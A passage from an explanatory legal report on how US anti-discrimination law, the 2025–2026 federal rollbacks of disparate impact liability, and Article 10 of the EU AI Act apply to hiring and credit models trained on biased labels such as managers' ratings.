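The Guidelines address selective labels less fully. They don't require an employer to hire anyone just to make a validation study possible, so it can validate a model on the people it hired. If low scorers weren't hired, the range of scores in the study is restricted, and the employer should document any statistical adjustment it makes for this. Such an adjustment relies on assumptions about how the people who weren't hired would have performed.

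A vendor's reputation, promotional material or customer testimonials don't count as evidence of validity. An employer can rely on a criterion-related study done elsewhere if the people in it did substantially the same work. The study should also have tested fairness for each major group in the employer's own labour market, unless the employer cannot feasibly run such a test itself.

### Accurate predictions of a tainted outcome

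Barocas and Selbst divided discriminatory models into those that are "not good enough" and those that are "too good". Courts can deal with the first kind more easily, at least in theory. A model that predicts badly enough will fail a validity study, and a claimant can propose a corrected version as the alternative practice. A model of the second kind uses features closely related to race to accurately predict something the employer may legitimately want, such as low turnover. It will probably pass a validity study, however many people it excludes.

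A model trained on biased labels is faulty but can look accurate. In the first section's test set of 1,000 files, the model's selections have a correlation of 0.63 with high ratings, where 1 would be perfect agreement. That is overwhelming statistical evidence of a relationship. The selections' correlation with good work is only 0.42, but the employer can't calculate this from its files. Barocas and Selbst warned that such models will perform well on standard validity tests.

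One answer is that the target must itself be job-related, however accurately the model predicts it. Barocas and Selbst first ask whether the target is job-related, and conclude that an employer could be liable for choosing one carelessly. Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, takes a similar view in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026), writing that the legal question for any screening device is "does it actually measure what the job requires?"

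This reply works well against labels that record only whom someone selected, such as the panel's decisions at St George's. It works less well against managers' ratings, because the ratings are supposed to measure how well people do their jobs. The fault is that managers apply the standard unequally, and a claimant would need a second measure of the work to prove it.

The third step may not help either. Barocas and Selbst doubted a court would find that an employer had refused an alternative nobody could identify. Many employers also buy packaged software they can't alter. A stricter rule, under which a test must be a true minimum requirement for the job, would catch these models, but Barocas and Selbst thought it would nearly end the use of such models in hiring.

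### Limits on correcting the scores

The US Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to adjust the scores of employment tests, or use different cutoffs, by race or sex. An employer that finds bias in its managers' ratings would therefore probably break the law if it used the managers' known error rates to correct men's and women's scores separately, even though this would make the scores more accurate.

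Replacing the label is safer, but the reason for doing it matters. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled that New Haven engaged in disparate treatment when it threw out the results of a promotion exam because White firefighters did better than others. The Court's reason was that the city had no strong basis in evidence for believing it would lose a disparate impact case. An employer with evidence that its ratings understate women's work has a better reason to replace them than one that only dislikes who was selected.

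### The 2025 order and the Justice Department's opinion

On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which aims to eliminate disparate impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible", as quoted in Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). The order directed the EEOC and other agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority, according to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026). The EEOC then decided to stop investigations based on disparate impact. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* reports that Kalpana Kotagal, the only commissioner appointed by a Democrat, later criticised the agency's enforcement plan, citing the growing use of AI tools with "inherent biases" in employment decisions.

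On 9 June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel went further and told the EEOC that its Guidelines were unconstitutional. It argued that nearly every hiring practice affects some group more than others, so liability based only on effects pushes employers to base decisions on race to avoid lawsuits. New Haven's exam was its main example. It also objected to the burden on employers, counting 34 "essential" items of documentation for a criterion-related study alone.

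The office's reading of Title VII would make each step harder for claimants. They would have to show from the outset that a specific practice caused the gap. Courts would presume that selection procedures are job-related, and only a practice with no plausible connection to the job could create liability. An alternative would have to be just as effective and no more costly, and a reasonable doubt about either would defeat the claim. A model trained on managers' ratings would then pass the second step almost automatically, because ratings have an obvious connection to the job even when the managers are biased.

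Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* reports that former EEOC leaders dispute this reading. They argue that the Supreme Court has long treated the rules on effects and on intent as compatible, and they criticise the office for relying heavily on Justice Scalia's separate opinion in the New Haven case, which no other justice joined. Crowell & Moring notes that the Justice Department's opinion doesn't have the force of law, so employers can still be liable, but it expects employers to use the same arguments in court. The opinion also doesn't address age discrimination, which falls under a different statute and is central to *Mobley v. Workday*.

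### Do the Guidelines still stand?

The Guidelines were still in effect when the Justice Department criticised them in June 2026, but they may not last much longer. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal hiring rules, has removed references to them from its regulations. In *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations* (2026), NT Lakis dates the change to 31 July and expects it to have little practical effect on private employers. OPM (2026) says federal agencies must still use job-related procedures based on sound job analysis.

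The EEOC's plans matter more for private employers. National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reported in July that the agency expected to issue a final rescission in November 2026, effective January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal has gone to the White House for review.

Rescinding the Guidelines would not change Title VII, and private claimants and state agencies could still bring cases. Employers would still have to prove that a challenged model is job-related, but they would lose the accepted method of proving it. According to National Law Review, courts may continue to find the Guidelines' principles persuasive because they reflect decades of research on testing as well as Supreme Court decisions.

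### Credit after July 2026

The federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination in lending, and Regulation B sets out how it applies. From 1977, Regulation B recognised an "effects test" modelled on *Griggs*. Under this test, a lender's practice could be unlawful because of its effects unless it met a legitimate business need that less harmful means could not reasonably meet as well. In April 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued a final rule that removed the test from Regulation B, effective 21 July.

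The bureau's main reason was that the Act's wording doesn't provide for such claims. Critics reply that Congress intended them. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026), from a consumer law group, points to Senate and House reports from the 1970s that endorsed the test, and to 50 years in which regulators and courts accepted it. The history favors the critics, but the bureau may have the stronger argument from the text. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) notes that the Act lacks the language that usually supports disparate impact claims, and that the Supreme Court may well agree with the bureau.

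Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) explains that under the new rule, a lender still breaks the law if it intentionally uses a neutral feature as a stand-in for race or sex. But a lender that uses a college's default rate only because it predicts repayment would comply with the rule, whatever the effect on Black applicants. A federal claim like the one against Earnest would require proof of intent under the new rule.

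On 27 May the National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations asked a federal court in Washington to strike down the rule. The Alliance argues that the rule makes harm from lenders' policies and algorithms more likely. The plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule in the meantime, so it is in force. Written arguments are due to continue until 12 January 2027, and Consumer Finance Monitor expects the losing side to appeal.

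Several other routes remain open:

- *Housing law.* The Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that people can bring disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages and home-equity loans. The housing department proposed in January 2026 to repeal its regulation on such claims, but that would not overturn the Court's decision.
- *State law.* Some states allow disparate impact claims over car loans, credit cards and other lending that housing law doesn't cover. New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that its state's law may do so.
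- *Private suits under the Act itself.* A borrower can still argue that the bureau has misread the statute, though a court would have to agree.

Title VII and the credit law don't cover the risk scores that judges use. The Constitution applies to courts, but the Supreme Court held in *Washington v. Davis* (1976) that a disproportionate effect alone does not violate equal protection. A defendant who objects to a tool trained on arrests would therefore need evidence of a discriminatory purpose, which a faulty label rarely provides.

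### Article 10 of the EU AI Act

European law addresses the target more directly. Article 10 of the European Union's 2024 AI Act governs the data used to develop high-risk systems, including those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Developers must set out their assumptions about what the data are "supposed to measure and represent". They must also examine the data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, take measures to prevent or reduce them, and identify gaps in the data. Under strict conditions, they may use sensitive information such as ethnicity to detect and correct bias.

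The Act as first adopted applies these duties from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them for hiring and credit systems until December 2027 at the latest. The original date still applies unless the EU has enacted a delay.

Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires a developer to examine its data whether or not anyone has complained, whereas an American employer must justify its model only after a claimant shows a disparate impact. A developer that trained a hiring model on managers' ratings would have to state that it was treating a high rating as a measure of good work, and then look for bias in the ratings. Article 10 also requires data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. But it doesn't specify how good a proxy must be, and a developer could argue that a file contains no error if it correctly records a manager's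 unfair opinion.
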